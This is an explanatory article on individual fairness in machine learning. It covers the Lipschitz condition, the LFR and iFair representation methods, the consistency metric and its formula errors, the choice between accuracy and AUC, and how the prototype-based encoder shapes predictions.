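# Individual fairness and downstream accuracy in learned representations: LFR, iFair and later methods

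## Individual fairness, learned representations and the accuracy at stake

A fair representation is a re-encoding of records about people under which similar people should receive similar decisions. Lenders, employers and courts rate people with statistical models, and a model trained on past decisions tends to inherit those decisions' biases. One remedy is to change the data before training a model on it. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced LFR, the first method for learning such a re-encoding from examples. *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) followed with a method that focuses on individuals rather than groups.

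Lahoti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search on Xing, a German career site. In January 2017, the top ten results for "Brand Strategist" were five men and five women. A man with 139 months of work experience and 25 months of education ranked 5th, while a woman with 123 months of work experience and 56 months of education ranked 30th. Her combined total is higher (179 months against 164), but most people who read such lists stop well before rank 30.

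The top ten nevertheless passes one published test of gender parity. In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), who collected the Xing data, test the top one, the top two and so on down a ranking. Each time, they count the members of the protected group and calculate how likely a count that low would be if a coin toss had decided each place. With a fair coin and a threshold of 10 per cent, a top three without a woman passes, since its probability is 1/8, and a top four without a woman fails, at 1/16. The test therefore requires at least one woman in the top four, two in the top seven and three in the top nine. The "Brand Strategist" list has two, three and four, and it would also pass with men as the protected group.

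The parity test does not compare one candidate with another, so the gap between ranks 5 and 30 cannot affect the result. However, Xing's ranking formula is proprietary and may use facts about the candidates that the two columns of months leave out. The example therefore shows only that people with similar values in those two columns can be ranked far apart while the list passes the parity test.

### Individual fairness and group fairness

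Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the complaint a mathematical form. Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. To state it exactly one needs a similarity metric, a function d that gives the distance between two people with respect to a task, here on a scale from 0 to 1. One also needs a classifier M that assigns to each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. The Lipschitz condition then reads, for every pair of people x and x′:

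D_tv(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

D_tv is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition becomes |ŷ_n − ŷ_m| ≤ d(x_n, x_m), where ŷ_n is the probability that person n receives a yes. If two applicants are at distance 0.05 and one has an acceptance probability of 0.60, the other's must be between 0.55 and 0.65. More general versions allow outcomes to differ by up to L times the distance, for some constant L.

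A classifier with a hard cut-off gives one person a certain yes and the next a certain no, so their probabilities of a yes differ by 1. The condition allows this only if the two people are at the maximum distance from each other. In a population where people vary gradually, an individually fair classifier therefore has to change its probabilities gradually.

A classifier can also satisfy the condition uselessly, by giving everyone the same probability of each outcome. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the condition as a constraint and use linear programming to find the classifier with the smallest expected loss that satisfies it. They expect an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, to supply the metric, and they expect the metric to stay open to public discussion. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is among the hardest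 parts of their scheme.

Group fairness is the requirement that a statistic of the outcomes be equal across groups. The statistic may be an error rate. In statistical parity, the form that matters most for LFR, it is the rate of positive decisions:

P(yes | protected group) = P(yes | everyone else)

Parity is easy to check, but a firm can meet it in bad faith. Suppose a firm has 100 male and 100 female applicants and interviews the 20 strongest men and the 20 weakest women, so that the acceptance rates are identical. Dwork and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling prophecy: an employer picks unqualified members of a group, then uses their failures as a reason to stop considering the group. In a milder variant they describe, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invites the best ones. The Lipschitz condition rules out the firm's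 scheme because the strongest woman has no chance of an interview and a man with the same record is certain of one. Their outcomes differ by 1, while the distance between them is close to 0.

Individual fairness can still allow large disparities between groups, as Dwork and colleagues illustrate with loan advertisements. In their example, 90 per cent of a protected group have low credit scores, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. A lender who shows the worse offer to everyone with a low score therefore shows it to a much larger share of the protected group. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition if the metric places people with high and low scores far enough apart.

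Dwork and colleagues also prove that the greatest difference in acceptance rates an individually fair classifier can produce between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them. This is the least average distance, measured by d, that the members of one group would have to move to match the other. Individual fairness therefore brings statistical parity when the groups are alike in the features that count for the task, but the two can conflict when the groups differ in those features.

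*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a conflict between equal outcomes for groups and equal treatment for similar individuals. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to achieve both kinds of fairness. It reports that, under common conditions, both can be achieved only in trivial cases, and that deployed systems still use individual fairness less often than group fairness because a similarity metric is much harder to specify than a list of groups. It also warns that a metric that reflects historical bias will pass that bias on.

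### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute (the feature, such as gender, race or age, that should not influence the decision) does not remove its information from the data, because other features carry it too. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, give the example of the postal code, which can stand in for race. Lenders used location this way in redlining, refusing service to whole neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or people of colour. Dwork and colleagues call such overlaps "redundant encodings" and note that they can exist without anyone being aware of them. In one study they cite, the declared preferences of a man's male Facebook friends were enough to predict whether he was interested in men, so removing his own stated preference from his profile would have hidden little.

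Le Quy and colleagues caution that also deleting every feature correlated with gender or race might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data, since these features often help to predict the label.

Ignoring the attribute can itself do harm. Dwork and colleagues imagine one community that steers its most talented students towards science and another that steers them towards finance. An organisation that recruits economists from both without knowing this will get the most talented students from the second community and less talented ones from the first. Deleting the attribute also doesn't prevent a classifier trained on the remaining features from putting its cut-off between two nearly identical people.

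### Encoders and the three parties

A learned representation replaces the whole record rather than only deleting part of it. An encoder f maps each original record x_n to a representation f(x_n), and a classifier h uses only that representation, so the prediction is ŷ_n = h(f(x_n)). The producer chooses f so that people who are similar for the task have representations that are close together, or so that the protected attribute is hard to recover, or both.

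This is called pre-processing. The alternatives are in-processing, which builds a fairness constraint into the training of one model, and post-processing, which adjusts a finished model's outputs. Both must be repeated for each new model. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, point out that the owner of a dataset often does not know who will use it or for what, and that the users may not care about fairness. If the data themselves are fair, the owner can release them once for many downstream tasks, meaning any predictions or rankings that others later make from the representation.

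McNamara and colleagues turn this into a division of labour among three parties, which Ruoss and colleagues adopt:

- The data regulator defines what fairness means for the task. In a lending market this could be a government authority.
- The data producer holds the original records and makes the representation. A credit bureau could fill the role.
- The data consumer, such as a bank, receives only the representation and trains a classifier on it.

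The idea goes back to Dwork and colleagues, who separated a trusted data owner from an untrusted vendor. In their example, an advertising network sorted web users into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to choose the offers it showed them. The argument is mainly about incentives. A bank earns money from accurate predictions and may earn nothing from fair ones, so it is safer to enforce fairness before the bank receives the data. McNamara and colleagues think the separation improves transparency even when one organisation fills every role. They use the term "cost of mistrust" for what is lost by separating the roles instead of handing everything to a single trusted party.

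The producer may also lack the labels. For example, a bank owns its record of who repaid, so a credit bureau might have to build the representation without it. LFR uses the labels in training and iFair does not, which explains much of the difference between them.

How much protection does the arrangement give? Dwork and colleagues show that if a randomised mapping satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so does anything a vendor goes on to compute from the outcome it draws. An encoder that released one randomly drawn category per person would thus bind every later user. LFR and iFair release vectors of numbers with no random draw, and there the guarantee depends on the consumer too. If the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor L_f and the classifier by at most L_h, then

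|ŷ_n − ŷ_m| ≤ L_h · L_f · d(x_n, x_m)

and the producer controls only L_f. A steep enough classifier can pull neighbours apart again. Whether real classifiers do so is a matter for experiment.

If a representation kept every detail of a person's record, a classifier could use the details that separate similar people. A fair encoder must therefore discard or distort some information, which may include information needed for the prediction. This creates a trade-off between how consistently a classifier trained on the representation treats similar people and how accurately it predicts.

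### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021, and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. All three datasets are still used to test new methods, for example in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025).

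Adult, which Lahoti and colleagues call Census, contains answers to the March 1994 US Current Population Survey. German Credit covers people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose risk of reoffending was estimated in 2013 and 2014 by a commercial tool of the same name. Health comes from the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict how many days patients would spend in hospital. Zemel and colleagues simplified the task to predicting whether a patient would spend any days there.

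A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. The rates below come from Lahoti and colleagues, who did not use the Health dataset.

| Dataset | People | Positive label | Protected attribute | Base rate, protected group | Base rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (Census) | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | gender | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | creditworthy | age | 0.67 | 0.72 |
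| COMPAS | 6,901 | reoffends within two years | race | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Health | 147,473 | any days in hospital that year | age (over 65) | not given | not given |

For COMPAS, the positive label is the bad outcome, so the protected group's higher rate is a disadvantage. Dataset sizes depend on the cleaning. Zemel and colleagues used the 45,222 Adult records that remain after dropping those with missing values, and Le Quy and colleagues count 7,214 raw and 6,172 cleaned records for COMPAS. Results from papers that use different versions of a dataset are therefore only roughly comparable. For rankings, Lahoti and colleagues add 2,240 Xing profiles and 27,597 Airbnb listings, which have no base rates because they have scores instead of yes-or-no labels.

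A model that predicted every label in Adult correctly would give positive decisions to 12 per cent of women and 31 per cent of men, a gap of 19 points, so exact statistical parity forces some errors. The corresponding gap is 12 points on COMPAS and only 5 on German Credit. The overall balance of labels also sets a baseline for judging accuracy. By Le Quy and colleagues' counts, a model that gave everyone the more common label would be right about 75 per cent of the time on Adult, 70 per cent on German Credit and 55 per cent on COMPAS.

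Fabris and colleagues doubt that any of the three most popular datasets, Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, is a good general benchmark. Predicting income from census answers has little social use, and both accuracy and fairness on Adult change if its arbitrary $50,000 income threshold is moved. German Credit uses the same code for single men and for women who are married, divorced or separated, so nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex. This doesn't affect LFR and iFair, which use age on that dataset. COMPAS has a more serious defect because its label records whether the police arrested a person again, and arrests depend on where the police patrol. A model that loses accuracy on COMPAS is worse at predicting arrests, but not necessarily at predicting crime.

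## How fairness and accuracy are scored

Researchers measure the trade-off by scoring how similarly a classifier treats similar people and how well it predicts. They usually score similar treatment with consistency, or yNN, which Zemel and colleagues introduced with LFR. Consistency is one minus the average difference between a person's prediction and those of their k nearest neighbours, the k people with the most similar records. (This k is unrelated to K, the number of prototypes.) Researchers score prediction with accuracy or AUC, and the same loss can look small or almost total depending on which they report.

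### The consistency formula and its correction

Zemel and colleagues printed the formula as

yNN = 1 − (1/(N·k)) Σ_n | ŷ_n − Σ_{j ∈ kNN(x_n)} ŷ_j |

where kNN(x_n) is the set of person n's k nearest neighbours. The formula compares one prediction with the sum of the neighbours' predictions, when it should use their average. Suppose k = 5 and every prediction is 1. Everyone gets the same result, so the score should be 1. However, the difference for each person is |1 − 5| = 4, which becomes 0.8 after division by k, and yNN comes out at 0.2. If every prediction is 0, the same formula gives 1.0. It would therefore rate rejecting everyone as perfectly consistent and accepting everyone as highly inconsistent. It can also miss real differences. If a person has a prediction of 1 and so does exactly one of the five neighbours, the difference is |1 − 1| = 0, although the other four neighbours got the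 opposite result.

Lahoti and colleagues, who call the error a "minor bug", take the difference from each neighbour separately:

yNN = 1 − (1/(N·k)) Σ_n Σ_{j ∈ kNN(x_n)} | ŷ_n − ŷ_j |

With k = 5 and every prediction equal to 1, all the differences are 0 and yNN is 1.0.

The faulty formula also found its way into software documentation. AIF360, an open-source library of fairness measures, printed it in the description of a function whose code does something else: it takes the absolute difference between a person's label and the neighbours' average label. The documentation for AIF360 version 0.3.0 still has the faulty formula, while that for AIF360 version 0.4.0 matches the code:

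1 − (1/N) Σ_n | ŷ_n − (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ kNN(x_n)} ŷ_j |

The two corrections agree for yes-or-no decisions. If a person's prediction is 1, no neighbour's can be higher, so all the differences have the same sign and averaging before or after subtracting gives the same result. The corrections can disagree for probabilities. Suppose a person has a probability of 0.5, while five of the ten neighbours have 0 and five have 1. The neighbours' average is 0.5, so the AIF360 formula gives this person a perfect 1.0, while Lahoti and colleagues' formula gives 0.5. The AIF360 score is never the lower of the two. Papers use both formulas under the same name. For example, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) takes the neighbours' average, with k = 5.

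### Who counts as a neighbour

Lahoti and colleagues find each person's ten nearest neighbours in the original records, without the protected attribute, although the predictions come from the learned representation. If they looked for neighbours among the representations instead, an encoder could raise the score just by moving people with different predictions apart.

The AIF360 code finds neighbours using every feature in the dataset, which can include the protected attribute. A woman's nearest neighbours may then be mostly women, and the code may never compare her with a man who has the same record. The search also includes the person being scored, so one of the five neighbours is usually that person, at distance 0. Someone whose decision differs from those of all four others then scores 0.2 instead of 0.

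Consistency scores also depend on the number of neighbours used. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026), a neural network trained on Adult without a fairness penalty had a consistency of 0.893 with five neighbours, 0.876 with ten and 0.866 with fifteen.

A more serious weakness of consistency is the distance it uses. The metric in Dwork and colleagues' condition measures similarity for the task, whereas consistency normally uses the distance between records as coded. Categories are usually one-hot coded, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for people who belong to it and a 0 for everyone else. Any two different categories are then the same distance apart, √2. If education is coded this way, a bachelor's degree is as far from a master's degree as from no schooling.

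Lahoti and colleagues also scale the features to unit variance, which changes these distances without making them more relevant to the task. If a share p of people belong to a category, its column has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so after scaling, members and non-members differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)) on that column. This difference is 2 for a category that covers half the people and about 10 for one that covers 1 per cent. Someone born in a country that accounts for 1 per cent of the records is therefore at least 10 units from everyone born elsewhere, while two people whose ages are one standard deviation apart differ by only 1 unit on age. Neighbourhoods tend to form around rare categories, whether or not these matter for the decision. One-hot coding creates many such columns, expanding Census to 101 columns and COMPAS to 431.

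A high yNN means that people with similarly coded records get similar predictions, but people who are equally creditworthy or qualified may still get different ones.

Small changes in the data can also alter who counts as a neighbour. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, shows that this can change the result of a neighbour-based audit even when every prediction stays the same. Suppose k = 10, and a person's tenth and eleventh closest matches are almost equally far away, but only one of them received a yes. A rounding difference could swap the two and change this person's consistency by 0.1. Maity derives sufficient conditions for the neighbours to stay the same. A simple one follows from the triangle inequality. If no record moves by more than ε, no distance changes by more than 2ε, so the ten neighbours stay the same if the eleventh person is more than 4ε farther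 away than the tenth.

### Constant predictions

A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction trivially satisfies the Lipschitz condition and gets a corrected yNN of exactly 1, for any features and any k. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. Applicants who could have succeeded at college have a justified complaint, and Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is not sufficient for fairness.

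Predictions that are close to constant also score well, so a consistency score means little unless one also knows how many people received a yes. Suppose a lottery gives 5 per cent of people a yes at random. Two people both win or both lose with probability 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so the lottery's expected consistency is about 0.905, although it ignores everything about the applicants. Lahoti and colleagues report a similar score, 0.90, for logistic regression on the original Census records.

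### Why accuracy hides the loss

A second measure has to expose the constant prediction, and on Census accuracy does this badly. A constant "no" is right about 76 per cent of the time on the full dataset, slightly more than on the cleaned version. The reason is that accuracy weights each kind of person by how common it is, and only about 24 per cent have a positive label:

accuracy = 0.24 × (share of positives identified) + 0.76 × (share of negatives identified)

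Suppose 24 per cent of the people in a dataset are high earners, and a classifier correctly identifies 60 per cent of them and 92 per cent of everyone else. Its accuracy is 0.24 × 0.60 + 0.76 × 0.92, or about 0.84. A classifier that labels nobody a high earner misses all the high earners but is right about everyone else, so its accuracy is still 0.76.

AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Because it compares one positive case with one negative case, the share of positives in the data does not affect it. A model that gives every case the same score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, because every comparison is a tie.

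In Lahoti and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression on the original Census records had an accuracy of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.77. When they tuned LFR for consistency alone, consistency (yNN) rose from 0.90 to 1.00, but accuracy fell to 0.76 and AUC to 0.51. Always predicting "no" also gives an accuracy of 0.76, so the 8-point drop erased the classifier's entire advantage over a constant prediction. The loss is easier to see in AUC, which went from 0.27 above chance to 0.01 above it.

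Lahoti and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated AUC from probabilities or from yes-or-no predictions. With yes-or-no predictions, AUC equals balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives correctly identified. For the illustrative classifier above, that is (0.60 + 0.92)/2 = 0.76, close to their 0.77. Zhao and Ng's network without a fairness penalty reached an AUC of 0.877 on Adult. The models and data preparation differ, so this is only a hint that Lahoti and colleagues used yes-or-no predictions. If they did, an AUC of 0.51 means that nearly everyone received the same decision, and the underlying probabilities may still have ranked people better than chance.

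### Two meanings of accuracy

The accuracy in the LFR paper is not the share of correct decisions. Zemel and colleagues define it as

yAcc = 1 − (1/N) Σ_n | y_n − ŷ_n |

where ŷ_n is a probability. Since y_n is 0 or 1, this is the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Lahoti and colleagues report accuracy without a formula. In its ordinary sense it is thresholded accuracy: it turns each probability into a yes or a no, usually with a cut-off of 0.5, and counts the correct ones.

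Thresholded accuracy and yAcc can differ widely. Suppose a model gives everyone in the Census dataset a probability of 0.24, the true share of positives. Its thresholded accuracy is 0.76, because every prediction becomes a no. Its yAcc is 0.24 × 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.64. A model that gives everyone a probability of 0 scores 0.76 on both. In general, yAcc is higher for overconfident predictions. If someone has a 70 per cent chance of repaying a loan, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a prediction of 1 has one of 0.70.

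The choice between yAcc and thresholded accuracy affects how much accuracy a fair representation appears to lose. A representation that blurs the differences between people tends to move their predicted probabilities towards the middle. If a creditworthy applicant's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, that person's yAcc score falls by 0.3, but thresholded accuracy doesn't change. The accuracies in the LFR paper are therefore not directly comparable with thresholded ones.

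### Pareto plots

Since neither score is enough by itself, Lahoti and colleagues plot AUC against consistency (yNN), with one point for each model. A model is Pareto-optimal when no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A line through the Pareto-optimal points shows the highest AUC any tested model achieved at each level of consistency. Its slope shows how much AUC is lost for a small gain in consistency.

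Zhao and Ng's results on Adult can serve as an example. They did not learn a representation. Instead, they trained a network with a penalty, weighted by λ, for predictions that differ from the weighted average of the neighbours' predictions. They tried thirteen values of λ, of which these are five:

| λ | AUC | Consistency (k = 5) | Worse on both measures than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8772 | 0.8928 | λ = 0.5 |
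| 0.5 | 0.8796 | 0.9003 | none |
| 5 | 0.8771 | 0.9119 | none |
| 50 | 0.8715 | 0.9216 | λ = 500 |
| 500 | 0.8737 | 0.9473 | none |

The models with λ = 0.5, 5 and 500 are Pareto-optimal. Increasing λ from 0.5 to 500 raises consistency by 0.047 and lowers AUC by 0.006. The network without a penalty is not Pareto-optimal, since a small penalty improved both scores. But its AUC is only 0.0024 below that of the model with λ = 0.5, and Zhao and Ng split the data with a single fixed random seed, so chance could account for the gap. A Pareto plot does not show whether such a difference would hold on another split.

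A model can also be Pareto-optimal without being useful. A model that predicts the same value for every input has an AUC of 0.5 and a yNN of 1, so it is Pareto-optimal unless another model has perfect consistency and a higher AUC. The Pareto front therefore usually runs from the most accurate model, however inconsistent, to one that has learned almost nothing. Choosing a point in between requires another rule, and different rules can favour different methods.

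The plot has another weakness when both scores come from probabilities. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, whereas consistency depends on the size of the differences between them. If every probability ŷ is replaced with 0.45 + 0.1ŷ, AUC stays the same and no decision changes at a cut-off of 0.5. But the differences between neighbours shrink to a tenth of their size, so a consistency of 0.90 becomes 0.99 and the point moves closer to the ideal corner of the plot. LFR's accuracy measure, yAcc, has an advantage here because it would drop sharply, for example from 0.80 to 0.53. The results in the table avoid this problem because Zhao and Ng calculated this form of consistency from yes-or-no decisions.

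### Criticism of the score and proposed replacements

Consistency is an average over people, so it can hide those who fare worst. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* credits this criticism to Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025), who also objected that the score is sensitive to the choice of distance. For yes-or-no decisions with k = 10, a consistency of 0.95 could mean that half the people each got a different decision from one of their ten neighbours, which is probably harmless, or that one person in twenty got a different decision from all ten.

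Waller and colleagues proposed two replacements, which Zhao and Ng define and test. Both use each person's own consistency, which for yes-or-no decisions is the share of their neighbours who received the same decision. The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose own consistency reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. In the example, it would be 1.0 in the harmless case and 0.95 in the other. Balanced Conditioned Consistency is the average of everyone's own consistency, with values below the threshold set to zero. For Zhao and Ng's network without a penalty, the proportional score on Adult was 0.914 with five neighbours. About 9 per cent of people therefore received a different decision from at least three of their five neighbours, which can't be inferred from the average of 0.893. A constant prediction still gets a perfect score on both replacements.

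Zhao and Ng propose a measure that also works with probabilities. For each person, they calculate a residual, the difference between the person's prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within a fixed distance τ, with more weight on closer people. They report the share of people whose residual exceeds a tolerance. If a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L for all pairs within τ, no residual can exceed L·τ. Residuals within this bound do not guarantee the condition, because neighbours' higher and lower predictions can cancel out in the average, as in the earlier example with a probability of 0.5.

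Defining neighbours by a fixed distance, rather than as the k nearest people, avoids comparing someone with dissimilar people when nobody similar is available. However, someone with no neighbours within that distance has a residual of 0 and so appears to be treated perfectly. Zhao and Ng therefore advise reporting the share of people who have at least one neighbour. They also point out that adding other people to the data or removing them can change a person's residual even when that person's own prediction stays the same.

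To check for cancellation, they also average the absolute difference in prediction over all pairs of neighbours. On Adult, raising λ from 0 to 500 reduced the average residual by 81 per cent, from 0.075 to 0.014, but the average pairwise difference by only 25 per cent, from 0.262 to 0.197. The residuals alone would therefore overstate how much more alike similar people's predictions had become.

The measures differ even more in which individuals they identify as treated inconsistently. Zhao and Ng ranked people once by their residual and once by their disagreement with neighbours on yes-or-no decisions. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was between about 0.15 and 0.36 on Adult and often close to 0 on COMPAS. This matters if the purpose is to find people who deserve a second look rather than to compare models.

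*Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) notes that consistency uses only point predictions, a single number per person, and develops measures based on how uncertain the model is about each prediction. For example, two applicants may both receive a prediction of 0.6, one because the model has seen many similar cases with mixed results and the other because it has seen hardly any.

Consistency also doesn't measure who is harmed. The difference |ŷ_n − ŷ_j| is the same whether person n did better or worse than a neighbour, so an applicant who is rejected while ten similar people are accepted gets the same score as one who is accepted while ten similar people are rejected. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, adapt scores of individual unfairness to measure how harm is distributed between subgroups. Their approach keeps the evidence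 of harm to each individual, which a person could use to challenge a decision. An average like yNN doesn't provide that evidence. It also can't guarantee anything to a particular person, which is why some later methods report the share of people for whom equal treatment can be proved.

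## Describing people by prototypes: the encoder shared by LFR and iFair

LFR and iFair have different training goals but almost the same encoder. The encoder compares each person with K prototypes, which are learned reference points in feature space. Each prototype has a value for every feature but need not match any real person.

### From distances to a rebuilt record

The encoder first measures the distance from a person's record to each prototype. In LFR, this is a weighted sum of squared differences over the D features, where α_i is the weight of feature i:

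d(x_n, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_ni − v_ki)²

A function called the softmax then turns the K distances into probabilities that add up to 1:

u_nk = exp(−d(x_n, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x_n, v_j))

The closer a prototype is, the higher its probability. One extra unit of distance divides a prototype's probability by about 2.7 relative to the others. The rebuilt record is the average of the prototypes, weighted by these probabilities:

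x̂_n = Σ_k u_nk v_k

LFR also learns a prediction w_k between 0 and 1 for each prototype and averages these in the same way, so that ŷ_n = Σ_k u_nk w_k.

Suppose there is one feature, with a weight of 1, and two prototypes, at 0 and 2, with predictions of 0.1 and 0.9. A person at 0.9 has a squared distance of 0.81 from the first prototype and 1.21 from the second. The softmax turns these distances into probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The rebuilt value is 0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, and the prediction is 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.42.

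| Original value | Probability of prototype at 0 | Probability of prototype at 2 | Rebuilt value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.90 |

The people at 3 and 4 have become practically identical. A rebuilt value is an average of the prototypes, so it can't lie beyond the outermost one.

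In *CSC 2515 Lecture 12*, Ghassemi and Grosse compare the prototypes to the cluster centres in K-means, a method for sorting data into groups. K-means assigns each person entirely to the nearest centre, so it would put the people at 0.9 and 1.1 in different clusters, and their predictions would be 0.1 and 0.9. The softmax blends the two prototypes, which reduces the difference between their predictions from 0.80 to 0.16.

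### What each method passes on

LFR passes on the probabilities u_nk, and iFair passes on the rebuilt record x̂_n. With ten prototypes, LFR would describe each person in the Census data with ten numbers. iFair would return all 101 columns in their original layout, so software written for the original records would not need to be changed to use them.

The choice between the probabilities and the rebuilt values can matter to a simple classifier. Suppose there are prototypes at 0, 1 and 2, and people in the middle repay their loans least often. A linear classifier trained on the probabilities can give the three prototypes scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. One trained on the rebuilt values has to score the middle prototype halfway between the other two, because it lies halfway between them. This restriction generally disappears when there are at most D + 1 prototypes. Lahoti and colleagues tried 10,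 20 and 30 prototypes on datasets with at least 33 columns, so the choice probably made little difference in their experiments.

### How the feature weights change the distance

A weight of 0 removes a feature from the distance, and a weight of 4 has the same effect as doubling the feature's scale. If gender has a weight of 0, a man and a woman whose records are otherwise identical get the same probabilities and the same rebuilt record. The rebuilt record still has an entry for gender, which is an average of the prototypes' values. Lahoti and colleagues observed that giving protected attributes a weight of 0 or nearly 0 made the representation fairer.

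LFR can learn a separate set of weights for each group. Zemel and colleagues wanted different qualities to count in different groups, as with the two communities that steer their most talented students towards different subjects. However, separate weights can give people with the same record different predictions. In the one-feature example, a person at 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.42 with a weight of 1 and 0.23 with a weight of 4. If the first weight applied to women and the second to men, the predictions for a woman and a man at 0.9 would differ by 0.19.

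### Why nearby people stay close

When everyone has the same weights, the prediction changes smoothly from one record to the next. The rate of change has a simple formula if we use the squared distance with all weights equal to 1.

The inputs to the softmax are the negative distances, z_k = −d(x, v_k). Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, gives the standard formula for its sensitivity. If z_k rises slightly, u_k rises at the rate u_k(1 − u_k), and every other u_j falls at the rate u_k u_j. If the record x moves, each input z_k changes at the rate 2(v_k − x). Combining the two gives

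∇u_k = 2u_k [(v_k − x) − Σ_j u_j (v_j − x)] = 2u_k (v_k − x̂)

A small move therefore raises the probability of the prototypes that lie further in that direction than the current rebuilt record. Multiplying by each prototype's prediction and adding up gives the gradient of the overall prediction:

∇ŷ = 2 Σ_k u_k w_k (v_k − x̂) = 2 (Σ_k u_k w_k v_k − ŷ x̂) = 2 Cov_u(w, v)

The last expression is twice the covariance between the prototypes' predictions and their positions, with each prototype weighted by its probability. With other feature weights, the slope along feature i is also multiplied by α_i.

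At x = 1 in the example, both probabilities are 0.5, and the rebuilt value is 1. The average of w × v is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, and the product of the averages is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The covariance is the difference, 0.4, and the slope is 0.8. The predictions at x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 differ by 0.158 over a distance of 0.2, an average slope of 0.79. This is slightly below 0.8 because the curve is steepest at x = 1.

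At x = 0, the slope is only 0.06, because one prototype has nearly all the probability and the covariance is therefore small. People near the same prototype thus get almost identical representations, and the representation changes mostly in the region between prototypes.

### When the map becomes steep

The covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the fact that a variable's variance is at most a quarter of its squared range, so its standard deviation is at most half its range. If R is the largest distance between two prototypes, it follows that

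slope ≤ R (w_max − w_min) / 2

Two people's predictions therefore differ by at most R(w_max − w_min)/2 times the distance between them. This is a Lipschitz condition, but its constant depends on where training puts the prototypes. In the example, the constant is 2 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.8, and the slope reaches this value at x = 1.

If the prototypes are at −9 and 11 instead, the midpoint is still 1, but the slope there is 8. The people at 0.9 and 1.1 get predictions of 0.11 and 0.89, almost as far apart as under K-means. Keeping the prototypes at 0 and 2 and raising the feature's weight to 10 gives the same two predictions. In both cases, the encoder is still mathematically smooth, but it does very little to keep the predictions for these two similar people close.

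The bound can be weak on real data because records with many features tend to be far apart. With 101 columns scaled to unit variance, two randomly chosen Census records have an expected squared distance of 202, or a distance of roughly 14. If two prototypes were that far apart, with weights of 1 and predictions of 0 and 1, the bound would be about 7, which would not limit how much predictions could differ between people more than 0.14 apart. Training may put the prototypes closer together or choose smaller weights, so the actual slope has to be checked for each trained model.

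A bank that accepts people only if their probability for the second prototype is above 0.5 will reject the person at 0.9 and accept the one at 1.1, even when the slope is gentle.

### Squared distance or its root

The two papers define the distance differently. Zemel and colleagues first mention the ordinary Euclidean distance as an example, but their formula with feature weights has no root. Lahoti and colleagues take a p-th root:

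d(x_n, v_k) = [Σ_i α_i (x_ni − v_ki)^p]^(1/p)

They describe p = 2 as corresponding to a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function of distance. This is correct for the squared distance, since exp(−d²) is bell-shaped, but exp(−d) has a sharp peak at the prototype.

With p = 2, the person at 0.9 has distances of 0.9 and 1.1 from the two prototypes. The predictions for the people at 0.9 and 1.1 become 0.46 and 0.54, and the slope at the midpoint falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

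The root also gives a stronger guarantee. Nair proved that the softmax's outputs change by at most half as much as its inputs, where many earlier papers had assumed a limit of one times as much. The result also holds when change means the largest change in any single input or output. A distance with a root obeys the triangle inequality, so the distances from two people to the same prototype can differ by no more than the distance between the two people. Together, these facts give

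|u_nk − u_mk| ≤ d(x_n, x_m) / 2

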